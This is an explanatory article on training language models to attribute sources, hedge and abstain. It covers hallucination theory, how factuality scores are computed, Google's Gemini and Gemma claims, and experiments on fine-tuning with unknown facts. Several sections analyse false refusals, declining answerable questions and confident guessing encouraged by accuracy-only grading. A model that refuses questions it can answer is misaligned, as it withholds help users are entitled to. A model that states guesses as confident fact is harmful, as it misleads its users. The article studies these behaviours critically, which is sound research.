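# Training language models to attribute, hedge and refuse: effects on hallucination and factuality scores

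## What this training teaches, and how factuality is scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. All of them sometimes state falsehoods fluently and without any sign of doubt, which researchers call hallucination. One remedy is to add training examples in which the model keeps to a supplied document, admits uncertainty, or declines a question because it lacks the knowledge. The effect of this training is hard to judge because a model that declines more questions makes fewer mistakes but usually gives fewer right answers too, and the common scores weigh those two effects very differently.

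### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this objective favours plausible text. It may teach the model many facts, but it does not aim at factual accuracy.

Post-training comes next, typically in the order described in *Gemini* (2023), a report by Google's Gemini Team. Developers collect prompts that resemble what users will ask. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they pair each prompt with a target response, written by a person or generated by a model, and adjust the language model's weights to make that response more probable after the prompt. Human raters then compare different responses to the same prompt, and developers train a separate reward model to predict the raters' preferences.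 In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

SFT trains a model to imitate target responses. It does not check whether the model had already learned the fact in a target response, or whether a target of "I don't know" is true of that model.

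### Two kinds of hallucination

Hallucinations can be divided using Jacovi and colleagues' distinction between truth about the world and faithfulness to a text in the prompt. A model can fail at the first by stating something false from memory. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

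A model can also add something that a supplied text does not support. Suppose it summarises a company's annual report and names the chief executive, correctly, though the report never mentions the name. The statement is true and still counts as a hallucination, because the task was to report what the document contains. The reverse holds as well: a faithful summary of a document full of errors contains no hallucination of this kind. (Some researchers draw the line elsewhere, and call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the prompt and "extrinsic" if it contradicts the training data or reality.)

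Language models would make false statements from memory even if their pretraining text contained no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by comparing two tasks: generating statements, and sorting an even mix of valid and erroneous statements into those two categories. Any language model can do the sorting by counting a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. They show that the model's error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus two correction terms that are usually small.

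Correct text is easy to tell from errors where there is a pattern, as in spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that the training text omits. For arbitrary facts like these, the proof shows that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

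The bound holds even when the pretraining text contains many examples of "I don't know". But it applies to a model whose probabilities match the statistics of its training text, and one of the two correction terms measures any mismatch. Post-training can change those probabilities, so the theorem explains where hallucinations come from but doesn't rule out that fine-tuning removes many of them.

### Attribution, hedging and abstention

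Here is one invented training example for each behaviour. Neither the town nor the painter exists.

| Behaviour | Prompt | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A council report containing the line "The 2019 count found 8,412 residents", followed by: Using only this report, say how many people live in Averley. | According to the report, Averley had 8,412 residents in 2019. |
| Hedging | In what year did the painter Ilse Marren move to Lisbon? | Probably 1954, though I am not sure of the year. |
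| Abstention | In what year did the painter Ilse Marren move to Lisbon? | I don't know when she moved to Lisbon. |

The attribution target contains only information from its source, so it leaves out the claim that Averley is a pleasant market town, however likely that is. Some attribution data also include explicit citations to a passage. If the report had no population figure, the right target would be a statement that the figure is missing, which would count as an abstention for lack of evidence.

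The hedging and abstention examples share a prompt because the question alone does not settle which target is right. That depends on the model. If it produces 1954 in most attempts but not all, the hedge describes its state fairly well. If it produces a different year each time, it should abstain. And if it reliably produces the correct year, training it to say "I don't know" teaches it to withhold an answer it has, which is a false refusal. A developer who writes abstention targets without testing the model is guessing about this. (Google's reports use "hedging" more widely, to include admitting that a prompt cannot be answered.)

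Abstention differs from a safety refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. *Gemini* lists about 20 types of harm and describes fine-tuning data written for requests that might lead to them. Whether a model should explain how to build a weapon doesn't depend on whether it knows how, and refusing matters most when it does. A model abstains when the question is harmless but it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer. The two responses can sound almost the same ("I can't help with that"), so a count of refusals that doesn't separate them reveals little about factuality.

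### Four outcomes and the scores built on them

A response to a factual question can be correct, partly correct, wrong or an abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual recall, illustrates these four grades with a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that the model is not certain without checking a source is an abstention. Many benchmarks leave out the partly correct grade.

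In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Its developers fine-tune it on abstention examples and repeat the test. This time it gets 36 right and 14 wrong, and abstains on 50. As a check on what the scores detect, the last column of the table shows the average result if the original model abstained on 50 questions picked at random, leaving 20 right and 30 wrong.

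| Score | Formula | Before | After | Random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 40% | 36% | 20% |
| Accuracy when answering | correct ÷ questions answered | 40% | 72% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all responses that were not correct | 100% | 22% | 37.5% |
| Index | 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions | −20 | +22 | −10 |

The training lowered accuracy but greatly improved the scores on the other three measures. Most users would probably consider it a large success, since it removed 46 wrong answers and lost only four right ones.

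The random column shows, however, that abstaining at random cuts the hallucination rate from 100% to 37.5% and raises the index by ten points without making the model any better at telling known facts from unknown ones. Only accuracy when answering stays the same, at 40%. A lower hallucination rate alone therefore does not show that a model has learned the limits of its knowledge. Accuracy when answering is better evidence, but a model could score 100% on it by answering one easy question and abstaining on 99 others.

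The hallucination rate in the table follows the definition that Jackson and colleagues use. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it does not get right. Even a strong model can have a high rate. One that gets 80 questions right, gets 20 wrong and never abstains has a rate of 100%. Other researchers use the same name for different fractions. After training, the example model gives wrong answers to 14% of all questions, 28% of the questions it answered, and 22% of those it did not get right, and a report could call any of these figures its hallucination rate.

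The index has a different weakness, because it can rank a model highly even if it answers nothing. A model that abstains on every question scores zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested.

None of these scores counts false refusals, because a single run of a benchmark does not show what a model could have answered. Researchers need a second test for that, such as the same model's answers before the training. Suppose the model in the example answered 40 questions correctly before training, and afterwards still answered 36 of them correctly but abstained on the other four. Then the false-refusal rate is 4 out of 40, or 10% of the questions the model could answer. Dividing by the 50 abstentions instead gives 8%, so researchers have to state the denominator here too.

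### When answering pays

A scoring rule determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost *c* points, and an abstention earn *r* points. If the chance of being right is *q*, answering earns on average

*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × *c* = *q*(1 + *c*) − *c*.

Abstaining earns *r* for certain. Answering is better when *q*(1 + *c*) − *c* > *r*, that is, when

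*q* > (*r* + *c*) / (1 + *c*).

Under plain accuracy, both *c* and *r* are zero, so the threshold is zero and any chance of being right makes a guess worth more than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because at least one candidate answer has some chance of being correct.

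The index sets *c* to 1 and *r* to 0, so its threshold is 50%. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Rewarding abstention can also raise the threshold. If wrong answers score 0 and abstentions earn 0.75 points, the threshold is again 75%, so this scheme encourages the same behaviour as a penalty of 3, although the total scores differ.

With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the original model scores 40 − 180 = −140 on the 100 questions and the trained model scores 36 − 42 = −6. Training has greatly improved the score, but the trained model would still do slightly better by never answering, which would score 0. Its score depends on the penalty, but it beats the original model at any penalty above 4/46, or about 0.09 points.

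Some researchers prefer the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when answering. It rises from 40% to 48% in the example. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the F-score but warns that guessing always raises its expected value when the chance of being right is above one half. The same algebra puts the break-even point lower, at about half the model's current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains by guessing whenever its guess has more than about a 20% chance of being right.

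These incentives show up in real models. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple filter on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, then gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed and abstained otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its average score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, while its penalised score rose from 0.02 to 0.21. Accuracy also fell and the penalised score rose for the other two models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the filter.

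Many developers track accuracy. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. In the 2026 experiment, when prompts stated the rule, all four models scored higher with the two-answer method than without it at every penalty, including zero, where the method chose the better of two answers and did not abstain. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The paper raises the objection that people seldom attach a penalty to their questions. A model that adjusts well to a stated rule may still choose badly when nobody states one.

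### SimpleQA, FACTS Grounding and AIS

SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, tests memory. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer. The question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, had answered incorrectly. Two trainers had to agree on every reference answer, and a later check suggested that about 3% of the questions are faulty. A grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted.

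SimpleQA measures hedging poorly because "probably 1954" gets the same grade as "1954", whether the answer is right or wrong. The revised grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) count a response as not attempted if it lists several candidates without settling on one, but hedging a single guess still doesn't improve its grade. To test whether a model's expressions of doubt are informative, researchers have to measure calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of those answers that are true. Wei and colleagues asked models to give a confidence percentage with each answer. A perfectly calibrated model would be right on three quarters of the answers it gave with 75% confidence. The models they tested were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated it.

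FACTS Grounding tests faithfulness to a supplied document. Jacovi and colleagues at Google assembled 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that a model can fulfill using the document. Three judge models read every long response, and each judge fails a response that contains even one unsupported claim. A model could pass this check with vague answers that claim almost nothing, so the judges also check whether the response meets the request. A response that all three find evasive counts as inaccurate. Counting evasive responses this way lowered the scores of the first models tested by 1 to 5%.

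When tested on responses that people had already labelled, the chosen judge set-ups passed between 32% and 56% of those labelled unsupported. The averaged scores may therefore be somewhat too high, and they are safer for comparing models than for estimating how often a model gives unsupported responses. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a second version with the same prompts and newer judges, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

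AIS, short for Attributable to Identified Sources, is an older measure that relies on human raters. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement as attributable if a reader would accept it with "according to this source" in front. Raters first decide, without seeing the source, whether they can understand the output. They then decide whether the source supports all of it, and one unsupported detail fails the whole output. Raters may make simple inferences. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out.

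AIS measures whether a source supports a text. Checking whether the source is true requires other methods. AIS can also expose faults in training data. Rashkin and colleagues applied it to a standard collection of news summaries, made from highlights that journalists had written for their own articles, and only 54% of the understandable summaries passed. A developer who fine-tuned a model on those summaries would be training it to add things its source does not contain.

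## Google's Gemini and Gemma reports, 2023 to 2026

Google has reported five times that adding training data to encourage attribution, hedging and refusal reduces hallucination. It first made the claim in December 2023 for Gemini, its main family of language models, and repeated it for four generations of Gemma, a family of smaller models whose weights anyone can download. Only the Gemini report includes measurements of the effect.

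### What Google trained Gemini to do

*Gemini* describes three behaviours the developers wanted, each defined by the prompts that call for it. When a prompt asks for facts and supplies no source, the model should not make any up. Such prompts include direct questions, like who the prime minister of India is, and requests like a 500-word speech in favour of renewable energy, which will probably contain facts. When a prompt supplies a text and asks for a response based on it, the model should stay as faithful to the text as possible. This covers summaries, answers drawn from a book, an email written from part of a meeting transcript, and citations like those of GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind model that supports its answers with quotations.

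In Google's wider sense of hedging, the model should acknowledge when a prompt has no answer. The main examples are questions with a false premise, such as "Why did Marie Curie turn down her third Nobel Prize?" (she was awarded only two), and questions that the supplied text cannot answer, such as "What budget did they agree?" when the meeting notes never mention money.

These cases differ from the question about the painter who moved to Lisbon, where the right response depends on what the model has learned. A model can handle the meeting notes by reading them carefully and the Curie question by recalling how many prizes she won. Neither requires it to detect a gap in its own memory. Training examples for the meeting notes are also easier to write, because a developer doesn't have to test the model first.

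To teach the three behaviours, the developers curated fine-tuning datasets for them and then applied RLHF. They built a test set for each behaviour. Human annotators fact-checked every response to the fact-seeking prompts, and the score is the percentage they judged inaccurate. Annotators also used the AIS measure to check responses that had to stick to a source. An automatic system judged the hedging.

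### What the comparison measured

Google compared Gemini Pro, the middle of three model sizes, with a version without factuality-focused adaptation. It later revised the report, and some of the figures changed. The table gives both sets of figures, with the 95% confidence intervals from the revision.

| Measure | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate responses | 7.9% → 3.4% | 6.7% (5.8–7.8) → 3.8% (3.1–4.8) |
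| Attribution (AIS) | 40.2% → 59.7% | 40.2% (37.9–42.5) → 60.0% (57.6–62.1) |
| Hedging accuracy | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 69.3% (no intervals) |

All three measures improved, and the improvements in the first two are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. Both versions describe the rate of inaccuracy as halved, but it fell by 57% in the first version and 43% in the revision. If the revised intervals are accurate, the true reduction could be anywhere from about a quarter to somewhat over half. The revision does not explain why the figures changed, and the original starting rate of 7.9% lies just outside the new interval for the same measure.

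The attribution result is more stable. The 50% increase Google describes is relative; the score rose by about 20 percentage points. After the training, 40% of responses still failed. Some of these failures may have been small, because AIS fails a response for a single unsupported detail, but a user who asked for a faithful summary could not have relied on getting one.

The hedging result looks the most impressive and is the hardest to interpret. Gemini's rate of correct hedging rose from 0% to about 70%. The test set probably contained only prompts that called for a hedge, since even a model that never hedged would have earned some credit on answerable questions. A model that hedged on every prompt would then have scored 100%. The increase shows that Gemini learned to hedge, but not whether it also started hedging on questions it could have answered.

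The inaccuracy score has a similar gap, because the report gives no count of correct answers or abstentions. In the revised figures, the training removed about 29 inaccurate responses per 1,000 fact-seeking prompts. The model may have given correct answers instead, or declined, or written something vaguer with fewer facts to check. If it declined, the best case is that it declined only those 29 prompts. But a model that declined 43% of all prompts at random would have produced the same fall from 6.7% to 3.8%. Such indiscriminate refusal is unlikely, but the published score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

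The fact-seeking prompts also seem to have been fairly easy. Even without the special training, annotators found no inaccuracy in about 93% of responses. The later and stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 24.9% on SimpleQA, which includes only questions that at least one OpenAI model had answered incorrectly. A model that is usually right on a set of prompts has few occasions to admit ignorance, so a low error rate there is little evidence of how it handles obscure facts.

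The experiment does not isolate the effect of any one ingredient either. The adapted model had data for all three behaviours as well as reinforcement learning, while the other had no factuality-focused adaptation. The natural guess is that the attribution data produced most of the attribution gain, but it may also have made the model more careful elsewhere. Finding out would take further training runs, each leaving out one ingredient.

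Another table in the revised report counts correct answers, which makes its results clearer than those in the factuality table. The developers fine-tuned an early version of Gemini Pro to use tools, including search. Its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 59.0% to 68.0%. On RealTime QA, which asks about recent news, it rose from 39.2% to 70.8%. Training a model to decline questions cannot by itself increase the number it answers correctly. The factuality table doesn't show how much of the improvement it reports came from more correct answers.

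The hedging results cover text, but Gemini also accepts images. In tests for bias, the developers showed the models photographs of people and asked about things a photograph usually can't show, such as a person's level of education. Some photographs did contain the relevant information, such as a person doing a job that requires a qualification. Annotators recorded whether the model declined and, if it answered, whether it relied on something visible. This design is better than using only unanswerable prompts, because it could expose false refusals as well as unsupported answers. But the developers report only that the models can make ungrounded inferences when prompted for them, and give no rate for either error.

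Training the models to hedge on text may not have carried over to images. For safety refusals, the developers found that text-only fine-tuning examples were ineffective for harmful requests that combined text and images, so they had to create new examples with images. They don't report a similar experiment for hedging.

### Balancing refusals against helpfulness

The developers describe the drawback of declining too often most directly when they discuss safety refusals. Telling users that a request violates a policy is harmless but doesn't help them, and false refusals don't help them either.

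Google tried to find the balance in two places, one of which was the mixture of fine-tuning data. The developers compared smaller models trained on different mixtures and used the results to choose the mixture for the larger ones. This saves a lot of computing, since each comparison needs its own training run. It also carries a particular risk for abstention, because a small model knows fewer facts and may need to decline questions that a large model can answer. The best share of refusals may therefore differ between the two.

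The other was the reward model, which scored each response separately for helpfulness, factuality and safety instead of giving it a single grade. Reinforcement learning needs one number to maximise, so the developers had to decide how much each score counted.

*Gemini* does not give the weights for helpfulness and factuality, which could determine whether the same model, trained on the same data, ends up cautious or overconfident. In an invented example, a confident wrong answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for factuality, while "I don't know" scores 0.2 and 0.9. With equal weights, the totals are 0.9 and 1.1, so training makes the abstention more likely. If helpfulness counts double, the totals are 1.7 and 1.3, and training makes the wrong answer more likely.

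If human raters give only an overall preference, they may choose a fluent answer with a mistake in it over an honest admission of ignorance, and the reward model learns the same preference. A separate factuality score can counteract this, as long as the people or models that supply it check the facts. The revised report adds that the value of human feedback depended greatly on which prompts the developers chose and how they generated the candidate responses. Raters can't choose an abstention on a hard question if none of the candidates abstains.

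### The same claim in four Gemma reports

*Gemma* (2024) introduced Google DeepMind's Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In describing how it filtered the fine-tuning data, the Gemma Team credits Gemini for the idea of adding examples of better attribution, hedging and refusals, and reports that doing so "improves performance on factuality metrics, without degrading model performance on other metrics".

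*Gemma 2* (2024) repeats the sentence. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) drops the credit to Gemini and the words "we find that" but keeps the claim, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) uses the same wording. The reports don't show whether the team ran a new comparison for each generation or carried the sentence forward from the previous report, so the four reports should not count as four independent experiments.

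In all four reports, the passage with the claim omits the number of examples the team added, shows none of them and names no metric. *Gemma* and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* do not give this information elsewhere, including in their appendices, and they contain no ablation of the data and no false-refusal rate for factual questions. The other two reports have ablation sections, but these test different choices.

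| Report | How the team trained the released chat models | What its ablation section tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma* | SFT on human and synthetic examples, then RLHF | No such section |
| *Gemma 2* | SFT mostly on a larger model's responses, then RLHF and averaging of models | Distillation, attention, network depth, prompt format |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | Distillation from a larger model, then reinforcement learning | Attention, long inputs, teacher size, image handling |
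| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | Similar to Gemma 3, with a mode for reasoning before the answer | No such section |

The missing metric names matter because Google uses "factuality" for different things. The table in *Gemini* counts inaccurate responses, which a model can reduce by declining to answer. The appendix of the same report lists factuality benchmarks that include Natural Questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where a model normally earns credit only for right answers. One would expect refusal data to improve the first kind of score. An improvement in the second would be more surprising and more valuable, since refusing can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. The Gemma claim could refer to either kind.

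The team may also have relied on comparisons by another model. To choose the fine-tuning mixture for the first Gemma, it generated responses from a test model and a baseline, shuffled them, and had a larger model choose between them. Some of the prompt sets targeted factuality. This method is fast, and the larger model can detect an unsupported claim if the source is in the prompt. When a question must be answered from memory, it can detect an error only if it has learned the answer itself.

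The phrase "without degrading" is just as open to interpretation. The claim could be true even if the model wrongly declined many questions, provided none of the team's other metrics counted false refusals. Most mathematics and coding scores would not reflect them, because a model that had learned to decline obscure questions about birthdays could still solve equations as well as before.

From Gemma 2 onwards, the teacher model can also affect when the student answers confidently and when it refuses. A larger model wrote most of Gemma 2's fine-tuning responses, and it had presumably learned many facts that the smaller student had not. When the teacher answers a question confidently and correctly, the student learns to answer confidently too, even if it has never learned the fact. It is also possible, though less likely, that a teacher's "I don't know" suppresses an answer the student had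 learned. The team also had the student generate its own responses and trained it towards the teacher's probabilities for each next token. This makes the examples resemble what the student would write, but what the teacher has learned still determines which continuations count as good.

Other training steps make it even harder to trace an effect to the extra data. For Gemma 2, the team averaged the weights of several models trained with different settings. For Gemma 3, it used reward functions for helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction-following and multilingual ability, while also trying to reduce harmful output. The team did not list factuality, though human feedback on helpfulness may have partly covered it.

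An ablation would fine-tune the same pretrained Gemma model twice, with the data that teaches attribution, hedging and refusal included in only one run. The team would then report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for both models, and false refusals for the model trained with that data. Outsiders can't do this exactly, because Google has released the models but not the fine-tuning data. They can compare a pretrained Gemma with its fine-tuned version, but any difference would reflect all of the post-training, not just this data.

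### What Gemma's public scores can show

The early reports include scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The Gemma Team used a multiple-choice version called MC2, which measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers on a fixed list. *Gemma* reports that the first instruction-tuned 2B model scored 31.8 and its successor, Gemma 1.1, scored 44.2, while the 7B model rose only from 44.8 to 45.3. In *Gemma 2*, the smallest model scored 43.7, slightly below its predecessor, and the 9B and 27B models scored 50.3 and 51.6. The model doesn't write its own answers in this test, so the scores don't measure whether it learned to hedge or decline.

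*Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives scores for two generations of Gemma and several Gemini models on SimpleQA, which measures recall, and FACTS Grounding, which measures faithfulness.

| Model | SimpleQA | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.2 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.2 | 36.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.3 | 75.8 |
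| Gemma 3 27B | 10.0 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.9 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 44.3 | 82.8 |

Models that recall more facts are not always more faithful to a source document. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lower than Gemma 2 27B on SimpleQA, which tests recall, but about 20 points higher on FACTS Grounding, which tests faithfulness. Within each Gemma generation, recall rises steadily with size, but faithfulness levels off. On FACTS Grounding, Gemma 2 27B scored only 0.4 points above Gemma 2 9B, and Gemma 3 27B scored slightly below Gemma 3 12B. A model apparently doesn't need to know much to stick to a document, so attribution is a promising skill to teach small models.

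From Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B, the SimpleQA score rose from 9.2 to 10.0. This is about 35 more correct answers out of 4,326 questions, a difference small enough that it could come from the particular choice of questions. The FACTS Grounding score rose substantially, from 62.4 to 74.9. Whether better attribution data contributed to this gain is unknown, because Google says it used such data for both generations but doesn't indicate in the reports whether it changed the data.

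Gemma 2 can take in only 8,192 tokens of text at once, while documents in FACTS Grounding run to 32,000. Gemma 3 27B can take in 128,000, so some of its improvement on FACTS Grounding may come from being able to read the whole document. The newer model was also better in general. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam in many subjects, was 67.5, up from 56.9 for Gemma 2.

But general knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 3 4B scored well below Gemma 2 27B on MMLU-Pro (43.6 against 56.9) and answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly, yet it scored almost eight points higher on FACTS Grounding. The longer context and the new post-training are more plausible causes, though these scores don't separate their effects. Long context alone is not enough, since Gemma 3 1B has a 32,000-token context and scored only 36.4 on FACTS Grounding.

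SimpleQA and FACTS Grounding scores, as Google reports them, can't show the benefit of refusal data. Gemma 3 27B got 10% of the SimpleQA questions right, but the table doesn't show how many of the other 90% it got wrong and how many it declined. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones would give −80 if it answered all of those wrongly and +10 if it declined them all, but the table would show 10.0 in both cases. FACTS Grounding marks evasive responses as failures, so more refusals could only lower that score.

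*Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives no score on either benchmark, and the closest tests it includes are of long inputs. On RULER, which largely tests whether a model can find and use information in a very long text, Gemma 4 31B scored 96.4 with inputs of 128,000 tokens, and Gemma 3 27B scored 66.0. That ability helps with attribution, because a model can't cite a passage it hasn't found. But a model could find the right passage every time and still add a detail from memory, which would not lower its RULER score. The report's safety evaluation also describes "unjustified refusals" as low, without giving a figure, but this concerns requests that the model might mistake for harmful ones.

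## Experiments on fine-tuning with facts the model does not know

Smaller experiments can isolate the effect of one ingredient in the fine-tuning data, which Google's reports cannot. Many of these experiments test an idea from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others, who had conjectured by 2023 that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know can teach it to guess, even when all the target responses are true. Suppose a fine-tuning example asks where a minor poet was born and gives the correct town, but the model never learned this fact in pretraining. The example then trains the model to name a town without knowing the right one. After many such examples, the model may guess just as confidently whenever it lacks an answer.

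### Grading each fact by what the model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short, single-answer questions built from entries in the Wikidata database.

The researchers first had to find out which answers the pretrained model already knew. They asked it each question in ten different prompts, each with four solved examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable next token and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four grades, according to how well the model knew the answer.

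| Grade | Ten most-probable-token answers | 160 sampled answers | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? |

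About a third of the questions were graded Unknown. The grading seems sound, since no fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning datasets of 6,142 examples each. They varied the share of Unknown examples from none to all and kept the mix of question types the same. The test questions were about different people and places, so fine-tuning could not supply the answers. A model that scored lower than another had therefore mostly failed on questions the pretrained model could answer. The researchers count these failures as hallucinations, although in some cases the model may have lost the fact altogether.

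### What it costs to learn unknown facts

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones (those in the other three grades). Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after five to ten epochs (complete passes through the training data), when it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues trained the model for 50 epochs, until it reproduced every training answer, and its accuracy on the development questions usually fell after the peak.

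Because the dataset size was fixed, more Unknown examples also meant fewer Known ones, which alone could have lowered the scores. To check this, the researchers removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. The removal made almost no difference if they stopped training when performance peaked. After 50 epochs, the model trained on the full dataset did worse than the one trained only on Known examples, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Unknown examples therefore did little harm until the model learned them.

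A linear regression across all the datasets and epochs gives the size of the effect:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples).

If the model learns Unknown examples that make up a tenth of the dataset, its accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points. The formula is approximate but accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For a model that has learned a dataset of only Unknown facts, it predicts an accuracy of 28.6%, while the measured accuracy was 25.8%.

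That model did worse even on facts it had known well. On HighlyKnown test questions, it scored 95.6% when the researchers stopped training early and 55.8% after 50 epochs. The harm extended to seven types of question absent from the training data, where it was a little over a third as strong. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model somewhat worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

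These results support the conjecture, but they don't imply that a few unfamiliar facts will severely damage a model's accuracy. With the natural mix of grades, accuracy was 43.5% with early stopping and 41.8% after 50 epochs, far longer than most developers would train. Early stopping is harder to apply when a dataset covers many tasks, because accuracy on each may peak at a different time. The study tested only one model, which is now several years old, and only short answers.

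The harm can come much sooner if every fact of a certain type is new. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, then used half of the 2,000 for fine-tuning examples and the other half for test questions. They kept the remaining 1,000 as a source of unknown facts.

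The baseline model trained for three epochs on known facts of all four types. Replacing all the birth years with unknown ones reduced accuracy from 54.9% to 25.2% on birth-year questions about people the model had learned about. The other three types showed similar losses. Replacing only some of the facts of one type did much less damage if known facts of the same type stayed in the data. Without those, even a few unknown facts caused a severe loss. This may be why Gekhman and colleagues, who mixed known and unknown facts within each type, saw little harm early in training.

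Dang and colleagues also found a simple fix. They trained a model mostly on unknown facts and finished with known ones, which made up 20% of the data. The model came close to the accuracy of one trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same known examples among the unknown ones worked less well, so the order of the data matters too. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the main experiments and also ran key tests on larger ones.

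### Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know"

Early stopping and filtering preserve a model's existing knowledge, but they don't teach it to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues therefore took a dataset in which half the examples were Unknown and replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know", which is the idea behind R-Tuning. The last two columns of the table can be derived from the two before them.

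| Answers to Unknown examples | Training stopped | Accuracy when answering | Questions answered | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Early | 43.0% | 100% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | Early | 61.8% | 58.7% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| True answers | After 50 epochs | 38.8% | 100% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | After 50 epochs | 61.8% | 55.6% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

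With early stopping, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers and about seven correct ones per 100 questions, so the relabelled model scores higher if each wrong answer is penalised by more than roughly 0.2 points. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was also above the 43% expected from declining at random, which shows that it had learned something about which questions to decline. With relabelling, long training no longer reduced accuracy on answered questions.

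But the seven lost answers are about 16% of those the other model got right, and many of them were probably false refusals. Half of the training targets were "I don't know", a much larger share than most developers would use.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why relabelling works. Fine-tuning can teach a model to connect a question with its answer by building on relevant knowledge from pretraining. For an unfamiliar question, the model has little such knowledge, and memorising each answer separately is slow. The model can lower its training error more easily by learning what the responses to unfamiliar questions have in common. If they are all names of towns, it learns to produce a plausible town. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" because it does not depend on which unfamiliar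 question the model receives.

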